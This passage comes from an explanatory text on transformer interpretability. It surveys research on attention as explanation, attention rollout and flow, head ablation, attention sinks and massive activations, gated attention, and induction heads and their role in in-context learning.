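- **Equal weights.** They trained the network with every word weighted equally. On a task that separates business news from world news, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention can't explain much where the network barely needs it, so they dropped both news tasks from their later tests.
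- **Random restarts.** They trained the network eight times from different random starting points. For records without diabetes, the weights already varied a lot between ordinary runs, which makes Jain and Wallace's altered weights look less remarkable.
- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
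- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second network to match the first one's predictions with different attention. It succeeded, although its weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had built text by text. When the simpler network borrowed weights from such an adversary, its score on film reviews fell to 0.700.

The borrowed-weights test is good evidence that trained attention picks out words useful for the task. It is weaker evidence about how the original network reached its decision, because that network may have used the weights differently from the one that borrowed them. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly distinguish plausible explanations, which give a reader a sensible reason for the output, from faithful ones, which describe what the model did. They think attention can still provide plausible explanations, but agree that the existence of adversaries should worry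 anyone who wants faithful ones.

Neither paper tested a transformer, so the measured correlations and the ease of finding alternative weights do not carry over. In the recurrent network, the attention layer sits directly before the classifier, and everything passes through it. BERT has 144 attention patterns, plus a residual stream that carries each position's vector past all of them. Changing one pattern might have no visible effect because other heads do the same work.

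Jain and Wallace's explanation of the cause does apply to transformers, which also blend words together, layer by layer. When they replaced the recurrent part of their model with one that handles each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients on film-review sentences rose from about 0.4 to 0.69. They suspect that the recurrent part blends the words together before attention reaches them, so the attention weight on "waste" applies to a vector that is partly about other words.

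Clark and colleagues answered the criticism differently. They wanted to know what BERT had learned about language, so a head that tracks direct objects counts as a finding even if the model doesn't use it for every prediction.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone would use attention to find out which input words mattered when other methods exist for exactly that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention agrees with measured importance, and concluded from experiments with people that it still didn't work as an explanation. A review by Mondal and Jagtap (2026), *In Transformer We Trust?*, agrees with the critics that attention doesn't provide a causal explanation, but reports that attention maps are still widely used for debugging. It presents Jain and Wallace's results as a problem for transformers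 without mentioning that they came from recurrent networks.

### What a line joins in a deep layer

BERT's direct-object head is in layer 8, after seven layers have added to the vector at "ate". As with "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower example, that vector may hold much besides the word. Clark and colleagues' score still shows that the object's position attends to the verb's position, but it doesn't show that the head retrieves the word "ate".

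In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input words. Both start by averaging the heads' attention patterns in each layer. They then mix this average equally with a pattern in which each position attends only to itself, which represents the residual stream carrying the old vector forward.

Attention rollout treats the resulting weights as proportions, multiplies them along each path from a deep position to an input word, and adds the products when several paths lead to the same word. Suppose that in layer 1 position 2 attends only to position 1, and the other two positions attend to themselves. In layer 2, position 3 attends only to position 2, so the picture of that layer has a single line from position 3. Under rollout, half of position 3's vector comes from its own word and half from position 2, whose vector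 is itself half word 1 and half word 2. The final shares are 0.25 for word 1, 0.25 for word 2 and 0.5 for word 3, so word 1 counts as much as word 2, although position 3 never attended to position 1.

Attention flow treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could pass from each input word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. Each of the three words in the example gets 0.5. These scores don't have to add up to 1 because attention flow considers one word at a time. It tends to mark a group of words as important without ranking them sharply.

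Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They compared how raw attention, rollout and flow ranked the input words with the effect of blanking out each word. For raw attention, the rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. In the last layer, rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70.

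The advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention nearly vanished on a pretrained model. For a compressed version of BERT that classifies sentiment, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. This may be because rollout and flow ignore the OV circuits and the MLPs, and give the residual stream a weight of one half regardless of its actual share.

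In models like GPT-2, both methods are also biased towards early tokens unless corrected, because the heads cannot attend to later tokens. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a text-generating model and used it to identify the relevant passages in a reading-comprehension test. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. A paper's own method usually scores higher in such comparisons, but this gap is wide.

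Recent papers make more limited claims about rollout. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "information flow" to mean only the flow that rollout defines, not the exact path of the model's internal vectors. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout to image models and notes that it is not specific to any one class, so someone who wants to know why a model chose "cat" over "dog" would get the same map for both.

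In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) changed the model instead. In one of their designs, heads can use context to decide where to attend, but they copy only from the original word embeddings, so a line in any layer leads to a word. The design raised the loss by about 3%, from 2.58 to 2.66, in small models trained on school materials. No one can apply it to an already trained BERT, and the experiments do not show whether the increase stays small in large models.

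### Removing heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, measured the effect of removing heads rather than examining their attention patterns. They set the output of one head at a time to zero, without retraining the model. In the encoder of an English-to-French translation model, which processes the source sentence, removing a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of 96 heads, and for four of those the quality improved.

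They also removed all but the best head in a layer. In a BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they could do this to any single layer without a significant loss of accuracy, but not to every layer at once. When they removed heads from the whole network, starting with those estimated to be least important, BERT could lose about 40% of its heads and the translation model about 20% before either got much worse. Most heads can therefore be removed one at a time but not together, as one would expect if one head can make up for the loss of another.

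The most direct link between appearance and importance comes from Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They worked on translation models with 48 encoder heads and found three recognisable types among the important ones:

- Positional heads attend to a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads beat a fixed-offset rule on some grammatical relation by at least 10%.
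- One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence.

The researchers then gave each head a gate that could shut it off and continued training the model with a penalty on open gates. An English-to-Russian model with 10 heads left lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely translations match human ones. On film subtitles, a model with 4 heads left lost no more than 0.25 points. The positional and syntactic heads were the last to be shut off.

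This is much better evidence that grammar-following heads matter than a picture of attention is, at least for translation. But the encoder kept learning while it lost heads, so the remaining heads could have taken over work from the others. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder, the half that writes the translation, so that it couldn't take over this work too. Their result shows how few heads are enough after the model has adapted, which may be fewer than it relied on before. Clark and colleagues removed no heads, so their scores don't show whether BERT needs its direct-object head when it fills in blanks.

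Later theory gives a reason so many heads are expendable. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified model with a known number of hidden features to detect and finds that about one head per feature is enough. With the ordinary softmax, heads that don't focus on the relevant token must attend to irrelevant ones, so some patterns shown in an attention viewer may have no function.

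Recent work also casts doubt on whether a head has one fixed job. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) accepts the 2019 findings that some heads specialise in linguistic relations and that many can be removed with little loss in performance. It also cites experiments by Nam and colleagues (2025), who trained gates on heads to see which help and which interfere, as evidence that a head's effect can depend on the context and on the other heads. If that holds for BERT, removing its direct-object head could hurt performance on some sentences but not others, and an average over a test set would hide the difference.

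## Attention to the first token

Most attention patterns in a generative model like GPT-2 have a bright column down the left-hand side, because nearly every position puts much of its attention weight on the first token, whatever the text is about. In the store prompt, the first token is the special marker before "After", which carries no information about John, Mary or milk. A position that draws weight in this way is called an attention sink. BERT's separator tokens are another example.

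In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured how common sinks are by counting the heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. These made up 77% of heads in GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and 99% in Meta's Llama 3 8B. With sequences of random tokens, the figures were still 70% and 91%, so sinks depend little on what the text means.

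Because the weights at each position add up to 1, a head cannot attend to nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. At most positions it isn't, and if the head spread its weight evenly, it would add a blend of irrelevant positions to the residual stream. Instead it attends to the start marker, whose value vector is the shortest of those the researchers plotted (the apostrophe's is the longest), so the head adds very little.

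### Dropping the first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted chatbots to keep running indefinitely without using up their memory. A model normally stores the keys and values of every earlier token, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones.

They tested this with Llama 2 13B on a 65,000-token book and measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

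| What the model keeps | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The last 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks in the first positions work almost as well as the original words, so the model needs some tokens there, but which ones matters little. The softmax suggests why removing them does so much damage. If the first token takes 0.8 of a head's attention weight and is then removed, every other weight becomes five times as large. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds a strong mixture of the remaining tokens' values.

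Not every model collapses like this. Falcon 7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90. Llama 2 7B needed several of its first tokens. Its perplexity was 11.88 with one kept and 9.59 with four. Xiao and colleagues think this is because the model's training samples did not all begin with the same token. When they trained a small model with a dedicated learned token at the start of every sample, it needed only that token.

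### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries of the residual stream are usually enormous at the tokens that act as sinks. In one example from Llama 2 7B, the largest entry was about 2,000, while the median size was about 0.2. In that model, these massive activations always appear in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, they appear only at the first token. They are an exception to the earlier advice to look for directions in the stream instead of individual entries.

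Normalisation helps these values create an attention sink. Dividing the vector by its overall size leaves two large entries and the rest close to zero. The head therefore computes nearly the same key for that position in every text, and training can shape its queries to match that key.

Sun and colleagues then changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear. Setting just four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B cut average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37% and made perplexity infinite. Setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. These activations are constants that later layers rely on. Someone who ran only the zero ablation might conclude that they hold vital information about the text, which is the danger Nanda saw in zero ablation.

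The sink's contribution to the residual stream is also nearly constant. When the model read "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the heads copied almost the same vector from the sink tokens to every position. A sink can therefore add to the stream without adding information about the text.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single entry in the input to one particular MLP controls whether the giant values, called massive activations, appear. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through Llama 2 7B. The MLP in the second layer adds them to the residual stream, where they stay until an MLP near the end adds roughly their negative. The paper also reports that changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations while leaving the sinks in place, so a sink doesn't require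 them.

### What a model gains from a sink

These researchers broadly agree that a sink lets a head do very little, but disagree about whether the constant it adds is useful and why models need so many idle heads.

Sun, Chen and colleagues think models use sinks to build a constant term into attention. Gu and colleagues tested a simpler idea, that heads only need somewhere to put attention that adds nothing to their output. They trained models of about 60 million weights and gave every head an extra learned key that belonged to no token, with its value fixed at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to 0%, and 73% of heads used the extra key instead. The loss barely changed (3.72 instead of 3.73). When the researchers gave the extra key a long, non-zero value vector, the sink moved back to the first token. This is good evidence that small models can do without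 the constant, but a large model that has already learned to rely on it may not be able to.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a function that scores each position independently, so the attention weights no longer had to add up to 1. In a model with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to about 2%, and the loss was slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07). In the small models, sinks came back when they made the new scores add up to 1. This suggests that requiring the weights to add up to 1 is at least part of the cause.

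Softmax may not be the whole cause of the first-token sink. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports one in Mamba, a type of language model that has no softmax attention. However, the paper measures the sink using implied attention weights calculated from a quite different mechanism, so it may not be the same phenomenon.

Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks are useful because they limit how much attention mixes information between positions. Every attention layer does some of this mixing, and after enough of it the vectors at different positions become hard to tell apart. Idle heads slow this down. If so, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. Counting only heads that give the first token at least 0.8 of their weight, they found sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. They also trained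 small models on the same amount of text cut into pieces of different lengths. Sinks hardly formed with pieces of 128 tokens and were much more common with longer ones.

The trend with size is less certain than the trend with length. Gu and colleagues compared five families of models and found that sinks clearly increased with size in only one. Their threshold of 0.3 may partly explain this, since many models already score close to 100% at that threshold.

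Barbero and colleagues' most direct test was to change one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measure how far the change spread through the model's internal vectors. It spread much further when they removed the start marker. But removing the marker can damage a model in other ways. One of their small models had always seen a marker in training, and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 without one. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may therefore have occurred because the model no longer worked properly.

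Sinks may also store information for later, though not on the first token of a model like GPT-2. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) mentions research that treats the sink as a staging area, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an argument that sinks in models that process both images and text carry information about the whole input. In GPT-2, the first token cannot attend to anything after it, so it cannot collect information about the rest of the text. A sink on a later token, such as a full stop, could collect information from the text before it.

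### Weight multiplied by length

Attention weights don't reflect the length of the vectors they multiply. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token and 0.1 on "Paris". After the OV circuit, the first token's vector has length 0.1 and the vector for "Paris" has length 5. Their contributions have lengths 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. "Paris" contributes more than five times as much, although it would be barely visible in the attention pattern.

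Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed plotting this product instead of the weight. In the notation used earlier, ignoring bias terms, it is

contribution size(i, j) = length of (weight(i, j) × x_j W_V W_O)

They applied it to the same Wikipedia data from which Clark and colleagues had concluded that BERT attends heavily to its separators. The separators still had large weights but contributed little. Across the model, separators with higher weights tended to have shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), while ordinary words showed almost no relationship (−0.06). This supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion that attention to a separator is a null operation. BERT also had shorter vectors for common words in general, which the weights alone did not show.

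A contribution's length still doesn't show its direction. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the direction for "Mary" minus "John" was (−1, 2). A contribution of (2, 1) has a length of about 2.24, but its dot product with that direction is −2 + 2 = 0, so it has no direct effect on the choice between the names. A contribution of (0, 0.5) is less than a quarter as long and adds 1 to the logit difference. Two long contributions can also cancel each other out. A sink that adds the same long vector in every text would look important on Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, even though the vector carries no information about the particular text.

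The vector's length also doesn't show whether any later component uses the head's output. Length is still a better first check than the attention weight, mainly for ruling out positions that contribute almost nothing.

### Models that remove or absorb the sink

Massive activations cause practical problems. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that those in Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold, and produced infinities. This gives engineers a reason to provide attention heads with another way to have no effect.

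One way is to change the softmax. Xiao and colleagues tested a version that adds 1 to the denominator:

weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / (1 + sum of e^score(i, k) over all k ≤ i)

If a head has two positions to draw on and both have a score of −3, the ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. The new formula gives each about 0.045, so the weights sum to about 0.09 instead of 1. But a small model trained with this formula still needed several of its first tokens. Its perplexity improved from 19.90 when it kept one to 18.01 when it kept four.

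OpenAI's open model gpt-oss replaces the fixed 1 with a term that each head learns. The Chinese company MiniMax tried a sink of this kind. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the learned term absorbed most of the spare weight in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the term out of the final design.

Gated attention has worked better. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied what each head had collected by numbers between 0 and 1, calculated from the residual stream at the current position. This lets the model shut off a head's output regardless of which tokens the head attended to. In a model with 15 billion weights, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76.

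Their control experiments help explain why sinks exist. When the gate could only take values between 0.5 and 1, so that no head could shut off completely, the first token received 45.1% of the attention. When the gate was the same for every input, it received 36.4%. The sink nearly vanished only when heads could close their gates at some positions and open them at others, as the idle-head explanation predicts. Putting the gate on the value vectors instead reduced the largest activations from about 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention, which is further evidence that sinks don't need massive activations.

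The gated models are evidence against Barbero and colleagues' claim that sinks are necessary for learning to use long texts. On a test of long-text ability, the gated and ordinary models scored about the same at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5). After both were adjusted to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Barbero and colleagues' broader point about mixing still holds, because a closed gate also stops a head from mixing positions.

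### Reading a bright column

A newcomer who sees a bright column on the first token can reasonably guess that the head is doing little at those positions on that text. The column is not evidence that the first word matters to the prediction.

A column of attention on the first token also doesn't mean the head is useless. Gemma's apostrophe head would show only this column on a text without apostrophes. Before dismissing a head, it helps to run it on varied texts and look for rows where the column fades, because at those positions the head is responding to something in the text.

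The column can also hide detail in the rest of the picture, because it takes up most of the colour scale. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, met this problem when they trained a network to fill in missing parts of attention patterns. The network reproduced the main patterns only after they took the logarithm of the weights. A logarithmic colour scale likewise helps readers see the detail, but it also makes negligible weights look substantial, so the lengths of the contributions are worth checking too.

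To test whether a sink matters in a particular case, a researcher can replace its contribution with its average contribution over many texts. If the output stays the same, it depended on at most a constant from that position. Deleting the first token is a much worse test because it changes every other attention weight in the row.

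## Induction heads in a two-layer model

When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises that token's logit. For example, if the text contains "Mr Dursley", the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" after a second "Mr". When nothing in the text has repeated, the head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in a two-layer transformer with no MLPs. Finding them is now a standard first exercise in interpretability, and it appears early in the ARENA course.

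### The repeated-token test

The student draws 50 tokens at random from the vocabulary and gives the model that sequence twice in a row. Nothing in the first half helps predict the next token, so no model can average a loss below ln(50,257) ≈ 10.82 there, the loss from giving all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. In the second half, a model can predict every token after the first by finding the current token's earlier occurrence and copying the token that came next. If it gives the right token a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is about 0.11.

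The student plots the loss at each position and sees it drop soon after the repeat begins. The drop alone doesn't establish induction, because a model that only gave equal probability to the 50 tokens it had already seen would lower its loss to ln(50) ≈ 3.91. So the student also checks the attention patterns. An induction head has a diagonal stripe in the second half, where position 51 attends to position 2, position 52 to position 3, and so on, always 49 places back.

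In ordinary text, a head might attend from "Mr" to an earlier "Dursley" because surnames often follow "Mr", without using the earlier "Mr". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where learned associations between words are no help. These sequences are also very unlike the training text, so a head that handles them must be following a fairly general rule.

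An induction head is defined by prefix matching and copying. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated. In copying, the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The prefix-matching score turns the stripe into a number. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use the 50-token version of the test and calculate, in effect,

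score = average over i of weight(second copy of token i, first copy of token i + 1)

A head's score is its average attention weight on the correct position across 1,000 random sequences. If the weights were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 at three positions, the score over those positions would be 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly would score between 0.01 and 0.02.

The copying score uses the head's output as well as its attention pattern. Olsson and colleagues multiply the output by the unembedding, subtract the average change in logits, and keep only the increases. They then calculate what share of the total increase, over all the tokens in the sample, goes to the token the head attended to, and rescale that share to run from −1 to 1.

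### How two heads produce the copy

Suppose the random sequence contains "river seven lamp", and "river" has just appeared again. The model has to raise the logit of "seven", which takes two heads in different layers.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At "seven", it copies the identity of "river" into the residual stream, in directions separate from those that hold "seven" itself. The stream there now holds both "this token is seven" and "the token before me was river".
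2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, the second "river". It forms its keys from the directions that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at "seven" encodes "river". Query and key match, and the head attends to "seven".
3. The induction head's OV circuit reads the identity of "seven" from that position and writes a vector that raises the logit of "seven".

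The same account can be written out with the formulas for an attention head. Let e_j be the embedding of the token at position j, and let P be the OV circuit of the previous-token head. If that head puts all its weight on the previous position, and we ignore normalisation and the other heads, the stream at position j before the second layer is e_j + e_{j−1} P. The induction head's score, leaving out the constant divisor, is then

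score(i, j) = (x_i W_Q) · (e_j W_K) + (x_i W_Q) · (e_{j−1} P W_K)

The last term compares the current token with the token before position j. Training can make this term large when the two tokens are the same and close to zero otherwise. If the score is 10 at the matching position and 0 at 99 other positions, the softmax gives the match a weight of e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 99) ≈ 0.996. With a score of 5, the weight would be only about 0.60.

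Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because an earlier head's output enters a later head's keys. In Q-composition it enters the later head's queries, and in V-composition it enters the values, so the later head passes on information the earlier head has already moved.

Two attention heads are enough for the induction mechanism. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a model with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs. The model was trained to recall the label paired with an item earlier in the sequence.

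### What one layer can do

A single layer can't do this, because its attention scores depend only on the current token, the token attended to, and their positions. To attend to "seven" because "river" came before it, a head needs an earlier head to have moved information about "river" to the position of "seven".

A one-layer model can learn skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier A makes C more likely after B, as in "keep … in mind". Most heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model use skip-trigrams for a crude kind of copying. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raise the logit of whatever token they attend to. But the QK circuit can only direct attention to tokens that tend to follow the current one in the training text.

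One group of skip-trigrams comes close to induction. The tokenizer stores " Ralph" with its space as one token, but splits "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". This works only for names whose pieces the model has learned. An induction head would complete any pair of tokens that had already appeared together, even one that never occurred in training.

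### From the pattern to the weights to ablation

An attention stripe suggests what a head does but doesn't show how. Elhage and colleagues checked the mechanism by computing eigenvalues from the weights. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If an OV circuit, traced from input tokens to logits, has a positive eigenvalue, some mixture of tokens raises its own logits. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but the induction heads' eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, both for the OV circuit and for the part of the QK circuit that compares the current token with each position's previous token.

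The researchers first noticed these heads by their strong composition with the previous-token head. Strong composition can have eigenvalues of either sign, so selecting them this way did not guarantee that they would pass this check. Passing doesn't prove that a head copies, though, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

The first account of this model was slightly oversimplified because a bug in the researchers' software hid some of the composition between heads. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous one.

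In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how much of a head's effect the simple account explains. He replaced the head's attention pattern with an idealised one and compared the resulting increase in loss with the increase from removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, avoided about 65%. Letting the pattern also match on the last two tokens avoided another 10%. Neither pattern accounted for the remaining quarter or so of the induction head's effect.

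To test whether predictions depend on these heads, Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small models and measured how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In attention-only models, almost all of this improvement came from the induction heads. Removing most other heads made the improvement larger. The researchers think this is because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from the context.

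The ablation method affects what the results can show. The researchers ran the model once to record every attention pattern, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and later heads forced to use the recorded patterns. When the previous-token head is removed this way, the induction head still attends to the right place because its pattern comes from the first run. The test could therefore make the previous-token head look unimportant, even though the induction head can't work without it. A full ablation, which lets the later patterns change, would reveal the dependence.

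Few cases in interpretability are this tidy, and the model was chosen to make this one so. A two-layer model has few routes from one head to another. Elhage and colleagues found that V-composition made little difference in this model, so they could study each head's effect on the logits separately. The model also has no MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer and which the researchers had made much less progress in understanding. The input helps too, because the model can do only one useful thing on random tokens, and the student knows in advance what it is.

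### The larger claim about in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in language models of any size. In-context learning usually means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt, but they defined it more broadly as the fall in loss as the model reads further into a text. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

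Their first evidence came from tracking 34 models during training. In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, induction heads appeared and the loss curve showed a visible bump. None of these changes occurred in one-layer models.

The predictions that changed were the ones induction would affect. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

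Induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model may first learn to combine heads across layers at this point, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. For the large models, they also had only 14 or 15 snapshots from all of training, so a coincidence in timing is less surprising.

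They therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head learns a number s between 0 and 1 and mixes neighbouring keys:

new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

The smeared key gives a single layer what the previous-token head normally provides. With it, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, explains what such training experiments add to ablation. Removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs that head at that point, but not that the ability arose because the head formed. The smeared-key result is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump in small models, though large models could have other mechanisms as well.

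For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied partly on examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that passed the random-token test and also did something more abstract. One attended from each word of a translation to the word in the original sentence that should be translated next. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These few chosen examples make it plausible that induction heads can support few-shot learning, but they don't show how much of it these heads account for.

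The paper's own grading of its evidence is more cautious than many later summaries of it:

| Models | Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | They contribute most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The researchers ran no ablations on the large models. Their evidence about those models consists of timing, examples and the similarity of the training curves to those of small models.

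"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also includes a result that casts doubt on its measure of in-context learning. After the jump, the loss was about 0.4 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, in both a tiny two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one. The large model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Since the measure gives both models about the same score, it probably misses much of what people mean by in-context learning.

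### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt tested the claim against a competing explanation. Earlier research had found heads whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. If the examples pair words with their opposites, for instance, adding this output to the model's activations as it processes a prompt without useful examples can make it produce opposites. The added vector is called a function vector, and the heads that supply it are called function-vector heads.

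To find these heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task, inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. They did this in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and classified the top 2% of heads on each score as heads of that type.

The induction heads and function-vector heads barely overlapped. In seven models, no head belonged to both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

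Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average, then tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

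The result was different on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank with model size. Much of the apparent conflict between the papers therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two different things. Induction heads help a model predict later tokens in a long text, while few-shot accuracy in larger models depends mainly on other heads.

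The control is limited because it spares any head that ranks highly on both scores. These might include the heads that Olsson and colleagues had in mind, which copy random tokens and also match abstract patterns. If a head does both, we can't tell from the experiment whether its contribution to few-shot learning should count as induction. The experiment does show that heads which do only literal induction contribute little in the larger models.

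Induction may still matter during training. In the seven models that Yin and Steinhardt tracked, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them started with high induction scores that later declined, and the researchers saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simple mechanism from which the more complex function-vector mechanism develops. Nobody can confirm this from the timing alone, and they propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

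The training data also affects when induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) report in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a simple equation combining batch size and context length predicts when they form, regardless of model size. How often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat strongly affects whether the heads form at all. These findings help explain why models of very different sizes went through the change together, but they don't show how much the heads contribute later.

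### What one plot leaves open

The stripe is good evidence of where the head attends on that input, but several different heads could produce it. Newcomers are likely to label the head an induction head without checking the alternatives.

A head that always attends 49 places back would have a perfect stripe and a perfect prefix-matching score on a repeated 50-token sequence, without comparing any tokens. Testing it on a repeated 30-token sequence would show that it isn't an induction head. Another kind of head attends to the earlier copy of the current token, not to the token after it. Its stripe is only one cell away from an induction head's, a difference that is easy to miss in a 100-by-100 grid.

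An induction head's attention stripe doesn't show which circuit produced it. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position into the current token's residual stream. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends there. This mechanism uses Q-composition instead of K-composition and needs no previous-token head. A student who sees the stripe in GPT-2 may therefore identify an induction head correctly but be wrong to assume that it uses K-composition.

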